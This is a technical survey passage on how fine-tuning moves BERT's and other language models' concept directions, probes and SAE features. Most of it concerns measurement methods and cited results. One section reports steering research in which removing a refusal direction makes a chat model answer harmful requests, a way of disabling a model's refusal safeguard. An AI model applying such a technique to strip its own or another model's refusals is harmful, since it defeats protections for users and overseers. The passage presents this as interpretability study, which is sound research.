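The MultiBERTs would allow a cleaner test. For each of several copies, we could train at least two SAEs with different seeds and match features by the correlation of their activations, both within and between copies. Suppose two SAEs on the same copy share 42% of their features. If SAEs on different copies share 40%, nearly all the disagreement comes from SAE training, whereas a figure of 15% would mean that the copies themselves must differ in ways that affect the features.

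*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* applies the same logic to models that change during fine-tuning. It retrains the SAE on the unchanged model with the same recipe and attributes any resulting drift to retraining. The control uses 12 seeds per layer, so it also measures how much this drift varies.

More stable dictionaries would make the test more sensitive. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Building one such dictionary for each MultiBERTs copy would remove much of the disagreement that comes from training the SAEs rather than from BERT. But it would also remove rare features, which may differ most between copies.

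## How far fine-tuning moves BERT's representations at each layer

Comparisons of fine-tuned BERT with the original show that fine-tuning changes the last few layers most and the early layers little, though how deep the changes reach depends on the task. Most of these comparisons measure whole hidden states, which can move a long way without changing a concept direction. We can usually compare concept directions in the two models directly because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, whereas pretraining seeds start from different random weights and require an alignment map.

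### Why the old coordinates still apply

Fine-tuning is short and uses a low learning rate, so there is little reason to expect coordinates to swap places. Sweeney's results on newer models support this.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took pairs of BERTs fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. They ran text through the early layers of one model and passed the hidden states, unchanged, to the remaining layers of the other. Joining the models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. This is direct evidence that the two models' coordinates were in the same order at that layer, because otherwise the later layers would have received scrambled input.

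Training runs from a common start can still drift apart, but this doesn't seem to be because their neurons end up in a different order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to the weights of image networks early in training. The changed and unchanged networks ended up far apart, and reordering the neurons of one to match the other did not reduce the gap.

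### A shift, a stretch and a rotation

Even with the coordinates in place, fine-tuning can move hidden states in ways that affect concept directions very differently. Suppose it does one of three things to the four words from the two-number example:

| Change | dog | car | dogs | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Shift: add (−3, −2) to every state | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
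| Stretch: triple the first number | (3, 1) | (15, 1) | (9, 3) | (21, 3) |
| Rotation: turn by 37° anticlockwise | (0.2, 1.4) | (3.4, 3.8) | (0.6, 4.2) | (3.8, 6.6) |

The next table compares each fine-tuned model with the original. The first two columns give the cosine between the old and new directions for grammatical number. The remaining columns give the average cosine between a word's old and new states, and two similarity scores. RSA here correlates the cosines between pairs of words instead of their distances, as some BERT studies do.

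| Change | Mean difference | Readout direction | States | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Stretch | 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rotation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

The shift causes a large change in two of the measures but leaves the mean-difference and readout directions unchanged, so a probe needs only a new threshold. The stretch changes the mean difference from (2, 2) to (6, 2), turning it towards the stretched axis. The readout direction stays at (0, 1) only because it gives the first coordinate no weight. The rotation turns both directions by 37 degrees, but the RSA and CKA scores remain perfect.

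Fine-tuning can also move different groups of words differently. If m₁ is the average movement of the plural states and m₀ that of the singular ones, then

new mean difference = old mean difference + m₁ − m₀.

A shift cancels out because m₁ and m₀ are equal. But if the singular words move by (2, 2) and the plural words by (−2, −2), the mean difference reverses from (2, 2) to (−2, −2). The average of all four words stays at (4, 2), so comparing overall averages would show no change.

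### How deep the changes go in three tasks

The most detailed early study of BERT's layers is by Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks:

- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the classifier reads only the CLS token.
- SQuAD asks for the answer to a question as a stretch of a given passage, so the output layer scores every token as a possible start or end.
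- Dependency parsing asks which other word each word depends on, and how. In "the dog barked", "dog" is the subject of "barked".

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares each layer with the same layer before fine-tuning, using 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences. The results are averages over three copies of BERT, each pretrained from scratch and fine-tuned on every task, so the pattern does not depend on one pretraining seed.

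They also tested which layers need to change. In one experiment they froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the layers above them. In another they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest.

| Task | Where RSA falls | When freezing hurts | Layers needed after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly at the top; still 0.84 at layer 11 | When the last two layers are frozen | About 3 |
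| SQuAD | Steeply after layer 7 | When three or fewer layers can change | About 5 |
| Dependency parsing | From layer 4 or 5 | Sooner than for the other tasks | More than for the other tasks |

The result for parsing is surprising because probes can read a good deal of syntax from BERT without fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole parse tree takes more layers than labelling single relations.

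A layer frozen during fine-tuning computes exactly what it did before, so every concept direction in it keeps its coordinates and meaning. Based on the freezing experiment, one could freeze at least the first half of BERT for MNLI and SQuAD with little loss of accuracy.

It is harder to infer changes in directions from the RSA results. Merchant and colleagues used cosines between tokens, so part of the fall in the upper layers could come from adding the same vector to every representation, which leaves all directions intact. A high score in the lower layers doesn't rule out a rotation, which would change directions without changing the cosines.

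### What probes find after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues therefore also trained new probes on each fine-tuned model. These "edge probes" are small neural networks that predict a linguistic label from BERT's frozen hidden states. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, and how much it changed.

| Probe for | Before | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
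| Phrase types | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependency relations | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Types of named entity | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Properties of participants, e.g. whether they acted on purpose | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations between entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

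Scores vary by about 0.7 between fine-tuning runs and by 1.0 between pretraining runs, so many of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. An untrained BERT scores 6 to 41 points lower than the original. Fine-tuning evidently does not erase this information, even when it is not obviously useful for the task.

But these probes are nonlinear and start afresh on each model, so they can succeed even if a concept no longer has a single direction. A second kind of probe, the structural probe, comes closer to testing linear structure. It looks for a matrix B such that

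||B(hᵢ − hⱼ)||²

approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's dependency tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their hidden states. After fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, a new B did slightly worse, mainly in the last layer. After fine-tuning on parsing, it did better from about layer 5. Because B is fitted again each time, it could use different directions in the two models. Whether the old probes still work is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

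### Fine-tuning changes familiar text more

The amount of change also depends on the text. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the RSA with unseen examples from MNLI and SQuAD, the fine-tuned models differed much more from the original BERT on text from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences. MNLI examples also differ from the Wikipedia sentences in format, because they are sentence pairs, but the trends were similar with only the first MNLI sentence or only the SQuAD question as input.

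A direction could therefore look stable on Wikipedia but have moved on the text the fine-tuned model processes in practice, because m₁ − m₀ in the formula above could be near zero for one kind of text and large for another. The layer profiles in the earlier table all come from Wikipedia sentences, so they probably understate the change on task text.

### How labels move apart

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured the distances between labelled groups, which bear more closely on concept directions. Their method, DirectProbe, works as follows:

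1. Group the hidden states into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two clusters overlap. A cluster includes all the space between its points (its convex hull).
2. Count the clusters. If there are as many as there are labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the separating boundary with the widest margin and record the width of the gap.
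4. List the gaps for all pairs of labels. The correlation between two models' lists says how similarly they arrange the labels.

In the four-word example, the singular and plural clusters are two parallel lines with a gap of 2. The gap stays at 2 after the shift, the stretch and the rotation, so DirectProbe can't show whether a direction has turned, though it can show whether fine-tuning has made a distinction clearer or harder to read.

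Zhou and Srikumar applied it to five sizes of BERT and five tasks: parts of speech, dependency relations, two ways of classifying the meaning of prepositions, and types of question. In the smallest model, the states for 17 parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 after. In BERT-base, the labels for every task except question types were linearly separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed them further apart.

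Fine-tuning on one task can also move another task's labels farther apart or closer together. The next table shows what happened to 40 preposition-function labels when BERT-base was fine-tuned on different tasks. Distances are measured from each label to its nearest neighbour, and accuracy is measured with a new probe for preposition function.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels with a larger gap | Labels with a smaller gap | Average change | Probe accuracy |
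|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition role (a similar task) | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so fine-tuning on it rewards the model for moving their representations closer together. A concept direction is most at risk when the new task gives both sides of the concept the same label. Fine-tuning on a task in which "dog" and "dogs" always get the same label might therefore shrink the gap between singular and plural, though Zhou and Srikumar did not test this.

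Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in one of the 25 cases. A four-layer BERT fell from 86.3% to 85.1% on preposition function, the task it was fine-tuned for. This model also had the largest divergence between training and test examples, with the correlation between their lists of gaps falling from 0.82 to 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar suspect a connection but draw no firm conclusion from a single case. In BERT-base, the correlation for preposition role fell almost as far, to 0.52, while accuracy rose by nearly 7 points.

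### Shared movement in the lower layers

Zhou and Srikumar tracked how fine-tuning moved the centre of each part of speech at each layer of BERT-base. In the lower layers, the centres moved a short way, nearly all in the same direction, while in the upper layers they moved several times as far and spread out. In a two-dimensional plot, the movements span about 4 by 6 units at layer 2 and 25 by 20 at layer 12.

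Movement in a common direction is close to the shift in the example, so most of it cancels when one mean is subtracted from another. This is some of the best evidence that concept directions in BERT's lower layers survive fine-tuning, at least for parts of speech. Interjections and symbols were exceptions and moved differently from the others even in the lower layers.

In the upper layers, the gaps between labels after fine-tuning still had a correlation above 0.5 with the gaps before it. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that even these layers change only slightly. That seems to understate the change, because at a correlation of 0.5 the old gaps account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. But Zhou and Srikumar used a learning rate at least six times as high as those Devlin and colleagues used, so ordinary fine-tuning may move the labels less.

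### One hundred runs from the same checkpoint

Fine-tuning has its own random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the original BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples.

The 100 runs behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI items. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of items on average. All 100 runs answered 6,526 of the 9,815 items correctly and 526 incorrectly.

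The fine-tuned models differed widely in accuracy on the challenge set HANS. They varied most on items whose second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relies on shared words will get these items wrong, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Type of item | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
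| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" → "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" → "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" → "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" → "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

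Across all five types, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated too. Sellam and colleagues' later comparison supports this, since pairs of MultiBERTs agreed less often on these items when their pretraining seeds differed.

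Small differences in test error between fine-tuning runs can be mostly noise from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on the paraphrase task MRPC. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in performance between runs.

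To find where in the network McCoy and colleagues' runs diverged, which HANS scores alone don't show, Brown and colleagues took the ten runs that did best on the word-overlap items and the ten that did worst. They joined the models in pairs, with the earlier layers from the first model and the later layers from the second, without a map between their representations. Within either group, joining models at any layer barely reduced MNLI accuracy. Between the groups, accuracy fell substantially once more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model. CKA also distinguished the groups only in the later layers.

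The runs seem to share most of their early and middle layers and to differ in how the last three or so layers use the output of those earlier layers. A direction for grammatical subjects at layer 6 could be nearly the same in a run that scores 0% on swapped subjects and one that scores 66%. But no one in these studies fitted such a direction in each of the 100 runs, and a change to a concept that isn't needed for MNLI might not affect MNLI accuracy.

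To test how stable fine-tuning is, Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs snapshots in pairs, using the same data order but slightly changing one model's weights. They blended the two fine-tuned models and measured how much the loss rose. Pretrained models were generally far more stable than untrained ones, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, the loss rose most for models that started from the final pretraining snapshot.

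*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts Llama's representations of social groups, and its results vary much less. The standard deviation of the measure across three seeds was 0.003 on each of two datasets. Three runs are too few to find rare outliers, but the result suggests that some internal changes can be reproducible even if behaviour on a challenge set is not.

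### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies confirm that fine-tuning changes the last layers most, in BERT and in much larger models. They also show how much the estimated change at each layer depends on the measure used.

In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines. Nadipalli averaged the states over each dataset and took the cosine between the averages before and after fine-tuning. This cosine was close to 1 in the first layers and fell most sharply after layer 10, especially for news. However, a concept direction can reverse without changing the average, as the example with opposite movements showed.

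*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses the same kind of average on a model that controls robots from images and instructions. Two versions fine-tuned with different forms of output had cosines of 0.98 to 0.997 in layers 16 to 28, and 0.917 to 0.938 in the last layer. Versions with the same form of output but different training tasks were closer in the last layer, at 0.973 to 0.992. Merchant and colleagues had also noted that BERT's last layer is particularly sensitive to the form of the output.

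Averaging is not the only problem. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, took the cosine for each token separately in Gemma 3 1B, a model with 26 layers. Chopra also passed the old and new states through the same SAE, trained on the original model, and compared the feature activations. These are the cosines after fine-tuning on 2,000 MNLI examples:

| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
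|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| SAE activations | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

If a state's length stays the same, a cosine of 0.96 between the state before and after fine-tuning means it moved by 28% of that length. This movement can easily be larger than the part of the state that encodes a given concept. The SAE exaggerates some movements because a feature switches off completely when its score drops below a threshold. A useful control would have been to move the original states by the same distance in random directions and measure how much the SAE activations changed.

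After subtracting the average movement, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the remaining variation at layer 7 across four tasks, but at most 17–33% at layer 22. Similarly, Zhou and Srikumar found that movements in BERT's lower layers concentrate in a few directions. If BERT's early layers behave like Gemma's, fine-tuning would change a mean difference there mostly along one known direction, and a researcher could check for this change.

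Newer studies also find that the amount of change depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) uses CKA to compare layers before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, changed the last layer little. Fine-tuning on sentiment (SST-2) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA) changed the upper layers more, and the change grew with the update's rank, which limits how many independent directions it can affect.

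Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can have very different representations in their top layers if their tasks differ. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares versions of one model fine-tuned to translate different languages. At layer 36, CKA was often above 0.95 on the source side but below 0.20 in some cases on the target side.

A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without being important for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2, Qwen2 and two Llama models on sentiment, question answering and translation. Hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers then estimated how much each connection between components mattered by corrupting the input and tracing the effect on the answer. The layers with the most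 important connections were often not the ones that had changed most. In BERT, fine-tuning could therefore turn a direction in layer 12 sharply with little effect on the answers, and a middle-layer direction that barely moves could become essential to the new task.

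## Whether concepts found before fine-tuning can be read afterwards

After fine-tuning, a newly trained probe can usually still find a concept in BERT, but a probe trained before fine-tuning can fail almost completely in the last layers. The clearest evidence for BERT comes from small neural-network probes, which are more easily disrupted than a single direction. In larger models that predict the next word, linear probes trained before fine-tuning often keep working even when the concept direction has rotated by 30 degrees or more.

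### The old-probe test and the new-probe test

Applying the old probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model tests whether the readout survived. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model tests only whether the information survived. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the four words from the two-number example in one of two ways:

| Word | Before | After a shift | After a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
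| dog | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) |
| car | (5, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 5) |
| dogs | (3, 3) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| cars | (7, 3) | (4, 1) | (3, 5) |

The old probe labels a word plural if its second number is above 2. After either change, it gets only two of the four words right, which is no better than guessing. A new probe can get all four right by using the second number with a threshold of 0 after the shift, or the first number with a threshold of 2 after the rearrangement.

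After the shift from the previous section, the old probe labels every word singular and needs only a new threshold. After the rearrangement, the second number separates dogs from cars instead of singular from plural, so no new threshold can fix the probe.

AUC can distinguish these failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen plural word scores higher than a randomly chosen singular one, with ties counting as half. The old probe's AUC is 1 after the shift and 0.5, the same as guessing, after the rearrangement. Accuracy and F1 depend on the threshold, so a low value of either may mean only that the states have shifted.

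### Semantic classes in BERT

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues ran both tests on BERT-base in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020), using 34 classes of meaning, such as location, food and organisation. "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy", so a probe has to use the information about context in the hidden state.

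The probe for each class and layer was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. It had about 790,000 parameters, whereas a linear probe on the same states has 769. Each pairing of a word with a class was tested on up to 100 sampled contexts and counted as correct if the probe was right about at least half of them.

Before fine-tuning, the F1 score rose from layer to layer. The second layer added 4 percentage points to the first, while the last two layers added little. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: tagging parts of speech, finding named entities, classifying sentiment (SST-2) and detecting paraphrases (MRPC). The largest change came from part-of-speech tagging. These are the scores at the last layer:

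| Model | Probes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | Trained on original BERT | 0.835 |
| Fine-tuned on parts of speech | Trained on original BERT | 0.072 |
| Fine-tuned on parts of speech | Trained on the fine-tuned model | 0.735 |

Probes trained after fine-tuning reach 88% of the original score, while those trained before it reach 9%. In the lower layers, both kinds of probe score close to the original, which fits how little those layers changed overall.

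Old probes lost more after training on part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition than after paraphrase or sentiment training. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the first two tasks train the output for every word, while the other two use only the CLS token. New probes did slightly better than the original ones after paraphrase training and slightly worse after sentiment and named-entity training. Zhao and colleagues think that in part-of-speech training, syntactic information displaced some of the semantic information in the top layers.

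The old semantic probes may have failed largely because fine-tuning moved most states to the "no" side of their thresholds, so the score of 0.072 doesn't show that the old readout was useless. A probe that answers "no" to everything has an F1 of 0, as the old number probe would after the shift in the example. An AUC score would have tested this explanation. The rule about half the contexts can also magnify a change, because a pairing goes from right to wrong if the share of correct contexts falls from 55% to 45%.

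The type of probe matters too. A linear probe's score changes only if a state moves along the probe's one direction. In Zhao and colleagues' probes, each of the 1,024 neurons has its own direction, and together these will normally span all 768 dimensions, so almost any movement changes the input to some of the neurons. A linear probe for "food" might therefore still have worked where these probes failed. The success of the new probes also doesn't show that "food" still has a single direction.

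### Clusters of words before and after fine-tuning

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, looked for concepts without training probes. They studied BERT, its relative ALBERT, and XLM-R, a multilingual model of a similar design. They fine-tuned each on sentiment (SST-2), MNLI and hate-speech detection, then compared it with the original as follows:

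1. Run the task's training text through both models and collect the hidden states at each layer.
2. Start with every state in its own cluster, and keep merging the clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, until 600 remain.
3. Treat each cluster with more than five different words as a concept, defined by its list of words.
4. Match two concepts if at least 95% of the words in one also occur in the other.

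A cluster of 20 words therefore matches only if at least 19 of them are in a single cluster of the other model. The threshold depends on the size of only one of the two clusters, so a cluster of 20 words can match a cluster of 200 that contains them.

Many clusters in the lower layers matched between the original and fine-tuned models. The share that matched fell with depth, to almost zero in the last layers. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers showed any overlap. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to ALBERT using the same weights in every layer, so it can't change its upper layers without changing the lower ones. In XLM-R, some concepts from the original model's upper layers reappeared lower down after fine-tuning.

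They also counted how many clusters corresponded to a known linguistic category. These are the results for models fine-tuned on sentiment:

| | BERT | XLM-R | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original concepts matched in the embedding layer | 52% | 46% | 38% |
| Clusters that match a semantic tag, before → after | 23.5% → 17.0% | 22.6% → 18.0% | 27.3% → 5.3% |
| Clusters that match a phrase type, before → after | 27.3% → 21.4% | 22.1% → 19.9% | 32.6% → 8.2% |

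Fine-tuning changes little in BERT's embedding layer, below the first Transformer layer, so the 52% there suggests that clustering itself adds noise. The noise may also grow with depth. When Durrani and colleagues compared the layers of an original model with one another, up to 40% of clusters overlapped in the lower layers but fewer than 10% in the upper ones. Unstable clusters could therefore explain some of the apparent loss of concepts in the upper layers. Comparing the clusters from two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed would give a baseline.

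New clusters formed around the task's labels in the last layers. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters the same way. The models had no such clusters before fine-tuning. After sentiment training, negative clusters dominated BERT's last two layers, while in ALBERT clusters with a clear polarity appeared from layer 3 onwards. Hate-speech training had a similar effect, but MNLI training did not. Single words often indicate a sentence's sentiment, whereas MNLI labels depend on how two sentences relate.

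The new clusters also affect the models' answers. Adding a word from one of the five most effective negative clusters to the start of a positive sentence changed BERT's answer in 41–44% of cases and ALBERT's in 69–77%.

A concept can lose its clusters and still be easy for a probe to read. After sentiment training, fewer than 5% of the clusters in BERT's last layers matched a part of speech, and Durrani and colleagues found the same trend for MNLI. Yet Merchant and colleagues' new probes for parts of speech lost only 0.2 points after MNLI training. The rearranged words in the example show how this can happen. Before fine-tuning, "dog" is closest to "dogs" and "car" to "cars", so two clusters would group the words by animal and vehicle. If fine-tuning divides the second number by 4, "dog" becomes closest to "car", and the clusters separate singular from plural instead. Neither old cluster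 matches a new one, but a probe that reads the first number works as before.

### When the information itself becomes harder to read

Fine-tuning can also weaken a concept enough that new probes do worse. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. They then trained new probes for the person's gender and measured codelength, as van der Wal and colleagues did for Pythia.

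Using the hidden states from the last layer of the original BERT-base made the encoding of the gender labels about 23 times shorter. Fine-tuning reduced this saving substantially in all three models, especially in the final layers. The saving was often smaller than in a model fine-tuned the same way from random initial weights. This fits Zhou and Srikumar's finding that labels move closer together when the new task treats them alike, since the new task gives men and women in the same occupation the same label. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classifier added on top.

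The result of the old-probe test also depends on which old probe a researcher has. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared ways to find the directions for gender and profession in BERT's CLS states. A probe could recover gender as well from the directions found by either an ordinary linear classifier or LEACE, a concept-removal method, as it could from the full state. But a new probe could still read much of the gender information after the classifier's direction was removed, and almost none after LEACE's was removed.

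BERT therefore has redundant information about gender, and one direction could stop working after fine-tuning while another still worked. LEACE guarantees complete removal only on the data used to fit it. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted it on a fine-tuned BERT, some information about the concepts remained in new biographies.

### Old linear probes in decoder models

The most direct recent tests of old linear probes use decoder models, which predict each word from the text before it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four such models to detect harmful requests. The training set, XSTest, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that use similar words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?".

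Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from the original. One was distilled, meaning it was trained further on answers written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the other was the developer's own chat version. The table gives the AUC for the distilled models and the angle between the old and new mean-difference directions.

| Original model | Angle | Old probe, original model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model |
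|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

In the chat versions, the direction turned by 17° to 34°, and the old probe's AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The margins of error allow for losses of up to about 0.045 in the distilled models, but a second set of prompts also showed no consistent loss.

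A turn of 35° should not reduce the AUC by much. Suppose that the harmful and harmless states form two round, normally distributed clouds of equal spread, with their centres d spreads apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Turning the clouds by an angle θ reduces their separation along the old probe to d cos θ. For the distilled Llama model, the new probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a d of 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35.1° gives 1.71, and an AUC of 0.886. The old probe scored 0.897, slightly better than this.

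In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angle. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was into directions that don't affect the probe's score. Another 38 directions, fitted to unrelated labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

The thresholds transferred less well. The probes falsely flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the original models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. AUC doesn't measure this kind of error, so a probe with a stable AUC may still need a new threshold.

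### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as probes, again in decoder models. It took the difference between mean activations on true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B and used this direction on the chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction differed in probe accuracy from the chat model's own by between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using its own, with effects that differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete change.

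The direction for refusing harmful requests did not transfer in the same way. Du and colleagues added it to make the chat model refuse harmless requests and removed it to make the model answer harmful ones. Tulu is a separate fine-tuned version of the same original Llama.

| Direction taken from | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
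| None (no change) | 0% | 98% |
| The chat model | 100% | 1% |
| Tulu | 98% | 36% |
| The original Llama | 8% | 95% |

Chat training deliberately teaches refusal, so it makes sense that this direction changed more than the one for truthfulness. The Tulu result is more surprising because two separate fine-tuning runs from the same original model produced partly interchangeable refusal directions, even though the original model's direction barely worked.

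Du and colleagues also report a very low cosine between the refusal directions of the original and chat models. This seems to conflict with Tsatsos, who found an angle of only 24° for the same pair of models, using a similar contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The methods may explain the difference. Tsatsos compared the two models at the same layer and averaged over the last eight tokens. Du and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best for steering, so their directions may come from different layers or tokens in the two models, which would make the cosine hard to interpret.

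### Old SAE features in fine-tuned models

An SAE trained on the original model can often reconstruct the hidden states of a fine-tuned one. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test in which an SAE trained on the original Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly for Gemma 2B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tests Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that, like BERT, predicts masked tokens. SAEs from the original model worked well in the instruction-tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest tested.

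An SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well after fine-tuning even when the set of active features has changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps one SAE fixed while a language model undergoes reinforcement learning. The share of variance left unexplained rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%, but the overlap between the old and new sets of active features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) fell from 1 to 0.716. If each set contains the 32 features active at one token, about 27 of them stayed the same. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so this drift also grew towards the output.

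Longer fine-tuning can increase the drift. In Chopra's tests on Gemma 3 1B, the cosine between old and new SAE activations at layer 22 fell from 0.740 after 400 MNLI examples to 0.557 after 2,000, and was still falling. It was about 0.71 after 2,000 examples of mathematics or safety training. Devlin and colleagues' usual three passes through MNLI use more than a million examples, though BERT may change at a different rate.

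### The missing measurement in BERT

No one appears to have published the cosine between a BERT concept direction before and after fine-tuning. In a related comparison within one model, Bhardwaj and colleagues found a high cosine between the gender direction in BERT's embedding layer and the gender directions in later layers, which suggests that much of the gender information passes to later layers in the same coordinates.

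The measurement itself would be simple. For grammatical number, it could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune several MultiBERTs copies on two tasks, sentiment and part-of-speech tagging. The usual set of tags distinguishes singular nouns from plural ones, while sentiment labels don't, so the number direction should change more after sentiment training if a task preserves the distinctions it needs.
2. Run the same labelled sentences through each model before and after fine-tuning, and take the hidden states of the same words at the same layer.
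3. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model, for both sets of states. Without this step, Tsatsos's cosines for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. BERT's outlier coordinates could have the same effect.
4. Fit the mean difference and the probe weights on separate halves of the sentences, and compute the cosines within and between the two models.
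5. On new sentences, compare the AUC of the old and new probes, and the accuracy of the old probe with its old threshold and with a new one.

The cosines within each model give the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.80 and the directions before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of 0.72, the direction appears to have turned by 44°. Dividing 0.72 by the ceiling corrects for noise and gives a cosine of 0.90, or a turn of about 26°.

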